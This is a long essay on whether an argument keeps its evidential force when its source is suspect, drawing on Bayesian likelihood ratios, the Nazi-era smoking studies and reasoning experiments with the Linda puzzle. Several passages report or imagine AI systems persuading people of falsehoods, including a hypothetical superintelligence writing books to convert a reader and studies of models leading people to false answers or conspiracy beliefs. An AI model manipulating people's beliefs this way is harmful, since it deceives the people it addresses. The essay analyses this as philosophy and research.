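# Does a good argument keep its force when its source is suspect?

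## The claim that a superior arguer's case is worth only its word, and three replies

People usually judge a report by who makes it and an argument by its content. Jurors distrust a witness with a grudge, but a proof of Pythagoras' theorem is still valid when a convicted fraudster recites it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have a term for each kind of judgment.

### Testimony and argument

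Testimony is a statement that a listener accepts because she trusts the speaker, without seeing the speaker's grounds. An argument is a set of premises offered with the claim that they support a conclusion. *The Role of Trust in Argumentation* (Dutilh Novaes, 2020) distinguishes the two by what justifies the listener's new belief. With testimony, the justification is her estimate of the speaker's reliability. With an argument, it is that she accepts the premises and sees for herself that they support the conclusion, as in the model case of a mathematical proof. Speakers often switch between the two within a minute. On a view that Dutilh Novaes takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, anyone who asserts something owes a justification on request, so a listener who asks "how do you know?" is already asking for more than testimony.

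Facts about a speaker can determine whether you have reason to believe their testimony. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives two examples. In the first, a stranger in the street utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered. Whether you should accept it depends partly on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child. In the second, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You have some reason to believe him, but you lose it when you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, even though you may have learned nothing new about the cars.

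Suppose the nine-year-old then recites a short proof of the proposition. Her age seems to matter much less, at least to a listener who can follow the proof. A source is suspect when the listener has reason to doubt the speaker's honesty, motives or competence. On the ordinary view, that doubt ruins the speaker's testimony but leaves the argument more or less intact.

### The reduction claim

One line of reasoning denies that the argument stays intact when the speaker is far cleverer than the listener. Its conclusion, the reduction claim, is that a far more capable arguer's arguments support a conclusion no more than its bare word would. The reasoning has four steps:

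1. A capable enough arguer could make any conclusion convincing to you.
2. Its argument would therefore convince you whether or not the conclusion was true.
3. Something that you would observe either way tells you nothing, so the fact that the argument convinced you is no evidence for its conclusion.
4. What remains is that the arguer chose to argue for this conclusion. The choice matters only if the arguer is honest and well informed, and those are the conditions under which you could have taken its word in the first place.

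"Convinced" has to mean that you find the argument compelling on its face, before you make any allowance for who composed it. Otherwise the third step looks absurd, since it would describe someone who firmly believes something but has no reason to believe it.

*on self deception*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a superintelligent AI writes a library for one particular reader, with a book for every major religion and another for atheism. Each book would very likely convince him if he finished it. The AI has allowed for his initial resistance and his knowledge that it is manipulating him. He picks the book on Zoroastrianism by throwing dice, reads it and converts. A sceptical friend objects that the book would have convinced him whether or not it was true. The convert answers that he took this into account, since he started out thinking it very unlikely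 that he would ever believe such a thing, and the evidence in the book was strong enough to overcome that.

The reduction claim rests on an answer from a commenter under the post. If the reader expects, before he opens the book, to find incredibly compelling evidence whether or not Zoroastrianism is true, then finding it should not change his probability that the religion is true. He might still convert because he had underestimated the AI and the book was better than he expected. In that case, the commenter adds, he is deceived by his mistake about the AI.

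The dice remove even the evidence for Zoroastrianism that the fourth step leaves, because the AI wrote a book for every religion and the choice of this one reflected nobody's opinion. The convert suggests that Ahura Mazda, the god of the Zoroastrians, may have nudged the dice. The suggestion is comic, but he is looking for the right kind of evidence. He needs something that would be more probable if Zoroastrianism were true than if it were false, and he can no longer get it from the book.

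Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and charitable giving. The second step also requires an arguer to succeed with falsehoods. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes a study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a large language model prompted to argue for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against one with others. None of these experiments required an arguer to win over everybody on everything, as the first step supposes. The reduction claim therefore concerns a limiting case, and it would also be useful to know how the value of an argument changes as arguers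 approach that limit.

### What it is worth to find an argument convincing

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an arguer convinces you 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The ratio is then 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying your earlier odds by this ratio gives your new odds, so even odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

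Counting cases gives the same result. If the arguer makes the case for 200 claims, half of them true, you end up convinced of 90 true ones and 30 false ones, so 75% of the claims you accept are true. A claim that you thought only 10% likely starts at odds of 1 to 9, and the same 3-to-1 ratio raises them to 3 to 9, which is 25%.

If the arguer improves until it convinces you 90% of the time whether its claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio becomes 1, and even odds stay even. You are then convinced of 180 of the 200 claims, and half of those are false.

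How much an argument should move you depends mostly on how often the arguer could convince you of a false claim. An arguer who became better only at defending truths, and went from 90% to 99%, would raise the ratio from 3 to 3.3 and your probability from 75% to about 77%. If the arguer stayed at 90% for true claims but convinced you of only 10% of false ones instead of 30%, the ratio would be 9 and your probability 90%. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) uses the difficulty of defending false claims to answer the view that an argument built backwards from a fixed conclusion is no evidence at all. dkl9 argues that making a convincing argument is hard, that a clever person with ordinary resources cannot do it for many false claims, and that a listener whom anyone can easily convince of falsehoods is convinced by the wrong things. On this account, an argument becomes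 weaker evidence as the arguer's skill rises, but it becomes worthless only when false claims are as easy to defend as true ones.

A failed argument is informative under the same conditions. The first arguer fails to convince you of 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones, a ratio of one to seven, so a failure lowers a 50% probability to 12.5%. Another commenter under *on self deception* likewise argued that if a book by a leading theologian contained only weak arguments, that would suggest that nobody could find strong ones, and would count against the book's conclusion. If an arguer convinces you of 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, neither success nor failure is evidence about the claim.

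The fourth step of the reduction claim adds the arguer's choice of conclusion. The ratio for the whole episode is the ratio for the arguer's taking up this claim multiplied by the ratio for its convincing you once it has done so. Suppose an adviser would press a given claim on you 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. The choice alone has a ratio of 3, which turns even odds into 75%. If the adviser argues with ordinary skill, and would convince you 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% if it were false, the product is 9, and even odds become 90%. If the adviser could convince you of anything, the second ratio is 1 and you are back at 75%. Its argument then adds nothing to its bare word, which is exactly what the reduction claim says. If such an adviser also defends whatever side it is assigned, the ratio for the choice is 1 too, and its case gives you no evidence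 for the claim.

A reader can use this arithmetic to work out what he ought to conclude, but he may not actually conclude it. The convert in the library had the calculation available and converted anyway. One commenter doubted that a human mind can keep following the rules of probability while something much cleverer is trying to make it break them.

### Three replies

The discussion so far treats an argument as a single observation, that it convinced you or did not, but a listener also learns what the argument is. Under *on self deception*, a commenter illustrated the difference with an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Learning that a playing card is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and the ace of spades is certainly an ace. Yet the probability that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13. Only turning the card over changes that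 probability. The commenter suggested that knowing a book contains strong evidence might be like knowing the card is black, and reading the book like turning it over. The commenter suspected that the comparison fails somewhere but was not sure where. Three replies to the reduction claim draw, in different ways, on what the listener learns besides the fact of being convinced.

One reply is that the reduction claim commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. Whether an argument is good depends on its premises and steps, which are the same whoever makes it. The convert in the library makes this reply himself. He once read a book on Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whose author began with the conclusion, arranged everything to convince the reader and left out the philosophical objections. The theorem is still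 true, and the book was right to present it as true.

Another reply is that arguments present considerations that listeners can weigh for themselves. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* contrasts a friend who lies about having slept three hours with somebody who makes an idle remark about stasis and change in Monet's *Haystacks*. You cannot check how long your friend slept, so you have to work out the truth from what he said and why he might have said it. The remark about Monet concerns something within what the paper calls your "epistemic reach", so you may discover by looking at the painting that it is right, even if the speaker neither knew nor cared. The psychologist Hugo Mercier, whom Dutilh Novaes quotes, makes the general point that exchanging arguments allows people to communicate when they do not trust each other enough to take one another's word.

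According to the remaining reply, an argument can do more than raise or lower the probability of its conclusion. It can also improve understanding, a grasp of how facts fit together that lets a person draw further inferences herself. Someone may learn the strongest objection to her own view from a speaker she distrusts, or see a connection she had missed, while her confidence in the speaker's conclusion stays the same. Dutilh Novaes, who doubts that argument can make up for missing trust, suggests that its value may lie in improving understanding instead.

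### What a listener takes on trust

The success of any of these replies depends on how much of the argument the listener can judge without relying on the speaker. Dutilh Novaes points out that somebody who says "A, therefore B" makes three assertions: A, B, and that A supports B. To believe B because of the argument and not because of the speaker, a listener has to judge for herself whether A is true and whether it supports B. Often she can do neither. Judging whether the premises support the conclusion may be no easier for her than judging a plain report that Miss Scarlet killed the butler. The subject may require specialist knowledge, and even when it doesn't, assessing arguments is harder than most people like to think. Dutilh Novaes notes that logicians have spent millennia cataloguing arguments that look correct but are not.

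A listener may take it on trust that the premises are true, that the steps hold, and that nothing important was left out. The speaker never has to assert the last of these.

A used-car dealer's argument can mislead a buyer in three ways. Suppose he says that a car has covered 40,000 kilometres and that engines of this model usually last 300,000, so this one should have a long life ahead of it. He may have wound back the odometer, in which case a premise is false. A buyer who knows little about engines also has to trust him that a model's usual lifespan is a fair guide to a single car. Even if the odometer reading is accurate and the inference reasonable, the previous owner may have driven the car for a week without oil. Everything the dealer said would then be true, and would support his conclusion until the buyer learned about the oil.

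The buyer can check a premise against another source, such as the service record. She can check a step in the reasoning by thinking it through, if she has the knowledge and the time. An omission gives her nothing to examine, and unless she knows what to ask, she depends on the dealer's candour without noticing it. True facts that someone has selected before passing them on are called filtered evidence, and a speaker can mislead with them without lying.

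An arguer can mislead through false premises, faulty steps or omissions, but not every argument carries all three risks. If a proof's premises are true and each step is valid, no hidden fact can make its conclusion false. In a logic puzzle, the premises are given and the listener can check each step. A hired advocate, however, can offer true premises and sound steps while withholding facts that would have changed the listener's mind.

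## The smoking studies from Nazi Germany: the charge of genetic fallacy

In 1939 and 1943, German researchers published studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. These studies are a good test of the charge that the reduction claim commits the genetic fallacy, because nobody now doubts their conclusion, even though nobody would defend their source. The institute behind the 1943 study had received money from Hitler's private funds, and its director was a high-ranking SS officer.

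### Two studies and their sponsors

Franz Hermann Müller did the earlier study for his dissertation at the University of Cologne. It was a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. According to Hothorn and Everitt in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge via Bayesian Inference*, he sent questionnaires to the relatives of people who had recently died of lung cancer, asking whether the dead person had smoked and how heavily. He put the same questions to a group of healthy people, but it is not clear how he chose them.

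Doll and Hill (1950) give Müller's figures in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, one of the British and American papers usually credited with the discovery. Of 86 men with lung cancer, 3 were non-smokers and 56 were heavy smokers. Of 86 healthy men in the same age groups, 14 were non-smokers and 31 were heavy smokers. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers was therefore 83 to 3 among the patients, about 28 to 1, and 72 to 14 among the healthy men, about 5 to 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4, where 1 would mean no association. The estimate is rough because so few patients were non-smokers. One more non-smoker among the patients would have lowered it to 4.0, and one fewer would have raised it to 8.2.

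Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger's 1943 study was larger and more careful. According to Dostrovsky's *Anti Smoking Initiatives in Nazi Germany* (2008), they sent questionnaires to the relatives of 195 people who had died of lung cancer and 555 who had died of other cancers, mostly of the stomach and colon, and also questioned healthy people. The other cancers matter because a grieving family may remember a dead man's habits differently from the way a healthy man reports his own. If that difference explained the whole association, the families of stomach cancer patients should have reported as much smoking as the families of lung cancer patients. Davey Smith and Egger note in *The first reports on smoking and lung cancer* that the results were similar whichever comparison group was used, and that Schairer and Schöniger also considered whether illness had led some people to give up smoking.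 By a modern calculation, chance alone would produce such a strong association less than once in ten million times.

The 1943 study came from the University of Jena's institute for research into the hazards of tobacco. Bachinger, McKee and Gilmore, in *Tobacco policies in Nazi Germany*, date its opening to 5 April 1941. Hitler gave 100,000 Reichsmarks of his own money to help set it up. Its director, Karl Astel, was a leading advocate of racial hygiene, the programme of keeping an imagined Aryan race pure, and he helped organise the killing of more than 200,000 disabled people. Racial hygienists regarded tobacco as a poison to the hereditary stock, so Astel had a reason, before the study began, to want a finding against smoking.

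It is less clear who funded Müller's study. Dostrovsky writes that the regime financed both studies, but the details he gives all concern the Jena institute, which opened two years after Müller published. He also points out that Müller never mentioned race and cited work by Jewish authors. German doctors already suspected tobacco before the Nazis took power. A doctor in Chemnitz named Schönherr drew attention in 1928 to how many of his lung cancer patients smoked, and Fritz Lickint was arguing in 1929 that tobacco caused cancer. Lickint had supported the Social Democrats. The SS investigated him for his politics, and the Jena institute refused to employ him.

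Later research confirmed the German findings. In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reviewed the evidence. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the committee's summary odds ratio from 25 case-control studies was 5.43, although single studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. Müller's ratio is so close to the summary partly by luck, since he had so few non-smokers. The committee also reviewed seven cohort studies, in which researchers record people's habits before anyone falls ill, so relatives' memories of the dead cannot distort the result. Smokers in these studies died of lung cancer at about 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. In the early 1950s Doll and Hill began a cohort study of 40,701 British doctors, whom researchers followed for fifty years. In 1986, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer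 control*, the World Health Organization's cancer agency recognised tobacco smoke as a carcinogen.

### How far the source explains the neglect

Dostrovsky reports that other researchers cited the 1943 paper three times in the 1960s and once in the 1970s. He thinks they cited it so rarely mainly because of where it came from. Many scientists associated all research from Nazi Germany with the experiments that doctors there had performed on prisoners, and the biologist James Watson recalled that some thought Nazi scientists could not have done good work.

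Müller's paper complicates this. Doll and Hill cited it in 1950 and listed its figures beside American ones from Schrek and colleagues, who had found 14.6% non-smokers among men with lung cancer and 23.9% among men with cancers elsewhere. Müller had found a larger difference. His paper also came from Nazi Germany, so that origin alone did not stop researchers from using a study. Dostrovsky attributes the difference in reception to the fact that Schairer and Schöniger had worked for Astel and Müller had not. That may be right, but German journals did not go abroad during the war, so a British or American researcher was much less likely to come across Schairer and Schöniger's 1943 paper than Müller's from 1939. Both explanations predict that foreigners would overlook the 1943 paper, so citation counts cannot show which is right.

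A German bibliography on tobacco and cancer, published in 1953, left out the 1943 study. Wartime distribution is harder to blame for this omission, because the compilers should have had better access to the journal than anyone in London or New York. Either stigma or carelessness would explain it.

Some of the neglect may also reflect the papers' limited value. In *On Being First in Epidemiology*, Stellman (2012) discusses an article by Alfredo Morabia, who disputes that Müller's was the first important study of smoking and lung cancer. Stellman contrasts the limited public health significance of Müller's study with that of the later American and British work. *What was the first epidemiological study of smoking and lung cancer?* (2012) questions Morabia's way of grading papers in retrospect, but agrees that the studies of the 1950s had far greater impact as measured by citations. Citations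 are a poor guide to quality here, because a good paper that people avoided for its origin would also have few. The 1943 study probably lost some readers because of its source, but nobody has shown how many.

Davey Smith and Egger describe another motive for silence, unrelated to doubts about the results. People who campaign against tobacco may fear that the Nazi connection will discredit them. They have some reason to. Bachinger and her co-authors collected examples of what the historian Robert Proctor calls playing the Nazi card. In 1995 the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran an advertisement showing a map of Amsterdam with a small walled-off area labeled "smoking section", an allusion to a ghetto. A pro-smoking website put a swastika beside its entry for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The comparison is also historically shaky, since propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels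 blocked a national campaign against smoking in 1941 and the army was giving soldiers free cigarettes. But even if every Nazi official had campaigned against tobacco, that would be no reason to think smoking restrictions are wrong.

### Why a bad origin does not make a conclusion false

The genetic fallacy resembles the ad hominem argument, which answers somebody's case by bringing up something about them, such as their character or motives. The two overlap because a person's motives are often part of how an argument came about, and Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, notes that logic textbooks often treat the genetic fallacy as a kind of ad hominem. But somebody can commit the genetic fallacy without attacking anyone, for example by dismissing a belief because it arose in a particular century or social class.

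Textbooks differ over whether accepting a claim because of its good origin is also a fallacy. Klement observes that some define the genetic fallacy only as rejecting a claim because of its origin, but then explain it by saying that origins are irrelevant, which would make acceptance a fallacy too. He gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to infer from this that her position is wrong. If she had taken the position even though it hurt her campaign, people might admire her courage, but it would be just as fallacious to infer that she was right.

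The charge of genetic fallacy is very strong when the question is whether a claim is true. Klement writes that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from looking or from a blow to the head. Likewise, smoking was as harmful in 1943 as it is now, whatever Astel hoped to find. The source of an argument doesn't affect whether the argument is good, either.

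Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects this with a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between how someone came to an idea (the context of discovery), which is a matter for psychology and history, and how well the facts support it (the context of justification). In one traditional definition, the genetic fallacy is treating something from the context of discovery as if it belonged to the context of justification. Ward reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction mattered to Reichenbach at the time because it implied that a scientist's being Jewish has nothing to do with whether his hypothesis is valid, and so ruled out any division between Jewish and Aryan science. Anyone who accepts the principle for that reason has to apply it to the research from Jena as well.

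### When origin is relevant

Klement accepts all this but still thinks that a belief's origin is sometimes good evidence of whether it is true. If you know that somebody with good eyesight formed a belief about a cat by looking at it from a few feet away in broad daylight, you can infer that the belief is probably true, because beliefs formed that way usually are.

The corresponding argument for falsehood rarely works. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. If you learn that a friend got a belief from one, you learn that he had no good reason for it, but the belief is as likely to be true as it was before he asked. The toy's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. You can infer that a claim is false from its source only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that the source is more likely to make the claim if it is false than if it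 is true. Klement calls a process that produces many more false beliefs than true ones "anti-reliable". His example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever her parents believe.

Astel's institute was not a source of that kind, because a racial hygienist who wanted to condemn tobacco would have condemned it whether or not it caused cancer. So even on the worst view of his staff, their finding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave a reader's belief about smoking unchanged. Its Nazi origin cannot make it more likely that smoking is safe.

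Often we have to guess where a belief came from, and Klement is most interested in arguments that begin from such a guess. Suppose you are sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but cannot remember how you learned it. You know that you don't pick up such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that you read it somewhere reliable, and you conclude that it is probably true. Some people argue in the same way for the historical claims of Christianity. They hold that whole communities believed the scriptures to describe a real man, and that the best explanation is that he existed and people passed on what he did.

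This kind of argument uses the origin of a belief as a premise, so a critic may challenge that premise by replying that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief at least as well. Textbooks condemn this reply, almost word for word, as the genetic fallacy, but Klement argues that it is legitimate here. If the critic is right, the argument from the existence of the belief fails, though the belief may still be true.

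Ward gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who traced the belief that an afterlife rewards the good and punishes the wicked to a child's feeling of helplessness, and concluded that nobody was justified in holding it. Even if Freud's history is correct, it shows only that some people hold the belief for a bad reason, and others might have a better one. But Ward also describes a driver who thinks his car needs servicing because it has started to make a clunking noise. The noise caused his belief and is also good evidence for it. For Ward, the mistake is to assume that how a belief arose automatically settles whether it is justified. He concludes that tracing the origins of beliefs is useful in inquiry even when the result is, strictly speaking, a fallacy. Suspicion about Astel's motives, for instance, would have been a good reason for somebody else to repeat the Jena study.

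Both philosophers note that new information cannot weaken a valid proof but can weaken an argument that makes its conclusion only probable. Klement describes seeing a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and inferring that he will buy something. This is reasonable until you notice he is wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. The argument from Müller's questionnaires to the dangers of smoking also makes its conclusion only probable, so a fact about its authors can affect its strength.

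### The data and the inference

A reader of the 1943 paper can judge some of it without trusting anybody in Jena. She can recalculate the percentages and consider whether bad memory or dusty workplaces might explain the difference, and whether the comparison groups deal with that. In Müller's paper, she can notice that he did not properly explain who his healthy men were. These checks test whether the data support the conclusion, and their results would be the same if the papers had come from Oxford.

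She cannot judge whether Schairer and Schöniger sent the questionnaires, counted the replies honestly, or classified difficult cases to suit their conclusion. The paper's numbers are testimony, and her reason for believing them is an inference of the kind Klement describes. The paper reports more smokers among the lung cancer patients, and the best explanation is that there were more. Astel's politics suggest a rival explanation, that the institute's staff reported what they knew their director wanted. She commits no fallacy if she takes that seriously.

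Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest team would find a clear association 95% of the time if smoking causes lung cancer and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 19, so finding an association raises a probability of 50% to 95%. Suppose also that the Jena team, under pressure, would report an association 95% of the time if smoking causes lung cancer and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so its report raises a probability of 50% to only 61%. If an honest team elsewhere then repeats the study and finds the same thing, the probability rises to 97%, compared with 95% from the honest team's study alone. The suspect study adds a little evidence, and its origin doesn't weaken the honest team's finding.

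Repeating a study does not remove the need for trust, since almost nobody who accepts the 1950 figures has seen Doll and Hill's records. But repetition does make a shared motive for fabrication implausible. It is hard to think of one that would lead racial hygienists in Jena, two epidemiologists in Britain and the teams behind the rest of the 25 studies to invent the same result. Repetition works less well against an error of method that all the studies share, and the cohort studies were more useful against such errors than another round of questionnaires.

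The Surgeon General's committee also faced a suspect source on the other side. Two studies of tobacco workers, both conducted by the American Tobacco Company, had found no increase in deaths among smokers. The committee dismissed them for "major defects" in their design rather than for their source. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and it had no record of how much any individual smoked. Even a reader who thought the committee was biased could check these objections. They also explain how an honest researcher might have reached the same wrong answer, which the company's motive could not.

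### Rating the same argument from different speakers

It is reasonable to doubt Astel's figures but not to conclude that smoking is safe. When people mark an argument down, it is often hard to tell which of these they are doing. *The Force of the Argument Source*, by Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, reports a 2018 survey experiment in Finland in which participants rated political arguments attributed to different people. The participants were 1,600 adults, representative of the country by age, gender and region, and a separate sample of 225 university students. Each person read two short arguments, each with one policy proposal and one reason for it.

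The researchers varied the speaker's interest in the proposal. One argument was that Finland must build more wind plants because renewable energy is an effective way to curb climate change. Some participants read that it came from the head of a company that builds wind plants, a partial source. Others read that it came from someone living near a loud wind farm, a reluctant source, or from a childless middle-aged person, an impartial one. In the national sample, another group read the arguments without being told of any speaker. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how good people in general would find each argument.

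Arguments from impartial speakers scored higher than the same arguments from reluctant speakers, by 0.45 points in the national sample and 0.52 among the students. Partial speakers did about as well as impartial ones overall, and significantly worse on only one of the six arguments, the one about asylum seekers. Arguments without a named speaker got about the same ratings as those from impartial speakers. The researchers had expected the speaker to matter less to people who cared about the issue, but found no sign of this.

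A wind-plant executive will praise wind plants whether or not they are a good idea, while someone who has to listen to one has a reason not to, so her support ought to be better evidence. Oddly, the participants rated her argument lower, and they also found reluctant speakers low in credibility. Herne and her colleagues suggest that people may have been confused by someone arguing against her own interests, and may have suspected a hidden motive. If so, the participants were responding to the source, but not to how likely it was to be right.

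The effect was modest, about half a point on an eleven-point scale. The arguments were deliberately simple and not very strong, and the researchers wonder whether the speaker matters only when the argument is weak. Other experiments have tested this more directly by varying the strength of the argument and the reliability of the speaker together. Many participants also forgot who had been speaking. After an argument about protection against dismissal, only 36% of those given an impartial speaker could name the speaker. The analysis also controlled for how credible participants found each speaker. Because the researchers expected a speaker's interests to work largely through credibility, this may have hidden part of the penalty for being partial.

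### Whether the reduction claim commits the fallacy

The reduction claim implies only that the AI's case gives us no more reason to believe its conclusion than its bare assertion would, not that the conclusion is false. Accepting the claim is like doubting the figures from Jena, not like inferring that smoking is safe. The convert to Zoroastrianism who defended himself with the book on Gödel's theorem was answering an objection that his friend had not made. He was right that a slanted book can defend a true theorem, but his friend's complaint was that the book gave him no way to tell whether its conclusion was true.

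A listener who accepts the reduction claim can still commit the genetic fallacy. She does so if she concludes that a thesis is wrong because a manipulative AI defended it, unless she has grounds for thinking that the AI defends falsehoods more often than truths. She also does so if she gives up a belief for which she already had good evidence merely because the AI has argued for it too. For example, someone who had read the 1950 studies and then learned about the Jena research would have had no reason to stop believing that smoking was dangerous.

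One of Klement's examples fits the reduction claim more closely than the smoking studies do. A mathematician has just finished a long proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether he has really proved it. He reassures himself that he is good at this, so the best explanation of why the proof looks correct to him is that it is correct. His argument rests on the origin of his conviction, so a critic may answer it by pointing out that he was exhausted or under pressure to publish. The reduction claim is a reply of the same kind to a convinced listener. She takes her conviction as a sign that the argument is good, and the rival explanation is that something much cleverer than she is built the argument to convince her. By Klement's standard this reply is legitimate, so the charge of genetic fallacy fails.

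Klement also notes a limit to this reply. The mathematician's reassurance is an argument about the origin of a belief, but the proof on his desk is not. Pointing out that he was tired weakens the reassurance but leaves the proof unchanged, so he or a rested colleague can check it again. The reduction claim can get from "your being convinced is no evidence" to "the argument gives you no more than the speaker's word" only if the listener has nothing to go on except the fact that she is convinced. Readers of the 1943 paper were in roughly that position with its figures until somebody else collected new ones. A listener who has every premise and step of an argument in front of her may not be in that position.

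## The logic puzzle explained by someone you distrust

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? You can answer yes, no, or that there is no way to tell.

The right answer is yes, though most people say there is no way to tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Either way, a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

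Suppose a known liar gives you this explanation. His record seems to make no difference, because the puzzle supplies the premises and you can check both cases yourself in a few seconds. An argument like this one, in which the listener can see that every step is correct, is called demonstrative. If any argument keeps its force when its source is suspect, this kind should.

That is a claim about how good the argument is. People might still ignore the reasoning and follow whoever sounds most confident, or reject a good argument because they distrust the speaker. Psychologists have tested both possibilities.

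### Arguments against confidence

A 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek gave some reason to expect that the more confident person would prevail. Pairs solved easy mathematical problems together, and seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong settled on the wrong answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate the effect of a good argument from that of a confident arguer in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

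The researchers gave the puzzle about Linda to 215 people online and asked each of them for an answer, a reason, and how confident they were in both. Each person then read a short written argument from another participant against their answer. The argument contained no signs of confidence, and its author had no special authority. The researchers excluded people who had given muddled or unusual reasons, leaving 185. Nineteen of these had solved the puzzle, and none of them switched after reading an argument for the tempting answer. Of the 166 who had given the tempting answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and 62 of those could then explain why it was right.

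Among people who had given the tempting answer, the more confident half were no less likely to switch than the less confident half (42% versus 36%, a difference that could easily be chance). People who thought highly of their own reasons were more likely to switch than people who did not (46% versus 30%). Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was short enough to produce a sudden insight before readers began to think up objections, but they say this explanation needs testing.

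The researchers might have chosen unusually persuasive arguments by chance, so they drew five at random from those that successful participants had written and showed them to new people. Of 83 people who had given the tempting answer, 49% switched.

Another control experiment bears more directly on the reduction claim, because it measured how often the argument convinced people when it was wrong. The researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. There is no way to tell, because the answer depends on whether Linda is married. They showed people the old argument for "yes" alongside the usual argument that there is no way to tell. Of the 26 people who had correctly answered that there was no way to tell, one switched. With the original question and the same two arguments, 21 of the 50 people who started from that answer switched. The argument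 for "yes" therefore convinced 42% of people when it was sound and about 4% when it was not, a likelihood ratio of about 11. That would raise a probability of 50% to about 92%.

The ratio is only a rough guide, since one person's decision produced the 4%. It also measures how well people resist a bad argument that nobody designed to fool them. A skilled deceiver would have written a new argument for the new question instead of reusing an old one. All the arguments for wrong answers in these experiments were sincere, so the results cannot show how participants would have coped with a clever liar.

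### Discussion, and a puzzle about a stamp

Tone of voice and facial expression, which a written argument leaves out, might give a confident speaker an advantage. Trouche and colleagues therefore had 98 students in Neuchâtel solve the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the 87 students in the final analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% after discussion. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had found the right answer alone, and all 11 groups adopted it. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. In five, a single student persuaded companions who had all agreed on the same wrong answer.

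An experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds showed the same pattern on two of three arithmetic problems. When at least one member of a group had the right answer to one of those two, the group adopted it in 14 of 15 cases. On the third problem, it did so in only 8 of 13.

In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He spends €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20. The tempting answer is €10, because buying back for €80 a stamp he sold for €70 feels like losing €10. Children who answered €20 had added and subtracted correctly, but Trouche and colleagues suspect they could not explain why €10 was wrong, and so found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. In an earlier study, 46% of undergraduates gave the tempting answer to a problem of this kind, but only 12% did when the problem described two different objects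 instead of one bought twice.

The stamp problem has a right answer and a short proof, and every child in the group could do the sums, but it still mattered who was speaking. A listener who can follow the correct argument but also finds the wrong one convincing may choose between them by judging the speakers.

### What distrust changes

The written arguments in these experiments came from other participants, whom readers had no particular reason to trust or suspect. *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) reports four experiments on whether people judge a demonstrative argument differently when they distrust its source. People's confidence in the answer the argument attacked did not affect their judgement, but their trust in the source sometimes did.

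Distrust could have this effect in two ways. A reader might study the argument, understand how it works, and mark it down because of who wrote it. Or she might glance at it, decide that a person like that is unlikely to be right, and move on without understanding it. Fewer people accept the argument in both cases, but the reader who studies it should take about as long as she would with a trusted source, and she should be able to solve a new puzzle with the same structure even though she rejected the explanation. The reader who only glances at it should be quicker and should fail the new puzzle.

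The researchers set new puzzles of this kind and measured reaction times. Their analysis favoured the attention explanation. Distrust changed how many times people considered the argument, but did not seem to directly change how they judged it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader has a 30% chance of seeing the point about Linda each time she reads the explanation. If she trusts the author and reads it three times, the chance that she sees it at least once is about 66%. If she distrusts him and reads it once, the chance is 30%. Far fewer people would accept the argument from the distrusted author, although each reading is equally likely to succeed whoever wrote it. A reader who does see the point has as good a reason for her answer as she would have had from an honest author.

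The evidence for this is indirect. A suspicious person might read more slowly because she is looking for a trick, so reading time alone can't show what she was doing. The result also applies only to arguments that a reader can check completely. Rereading the puzzle is likely to help, but rereading a misleading speech gives the speaker another chance to mislead her.

### How the right answer spreads

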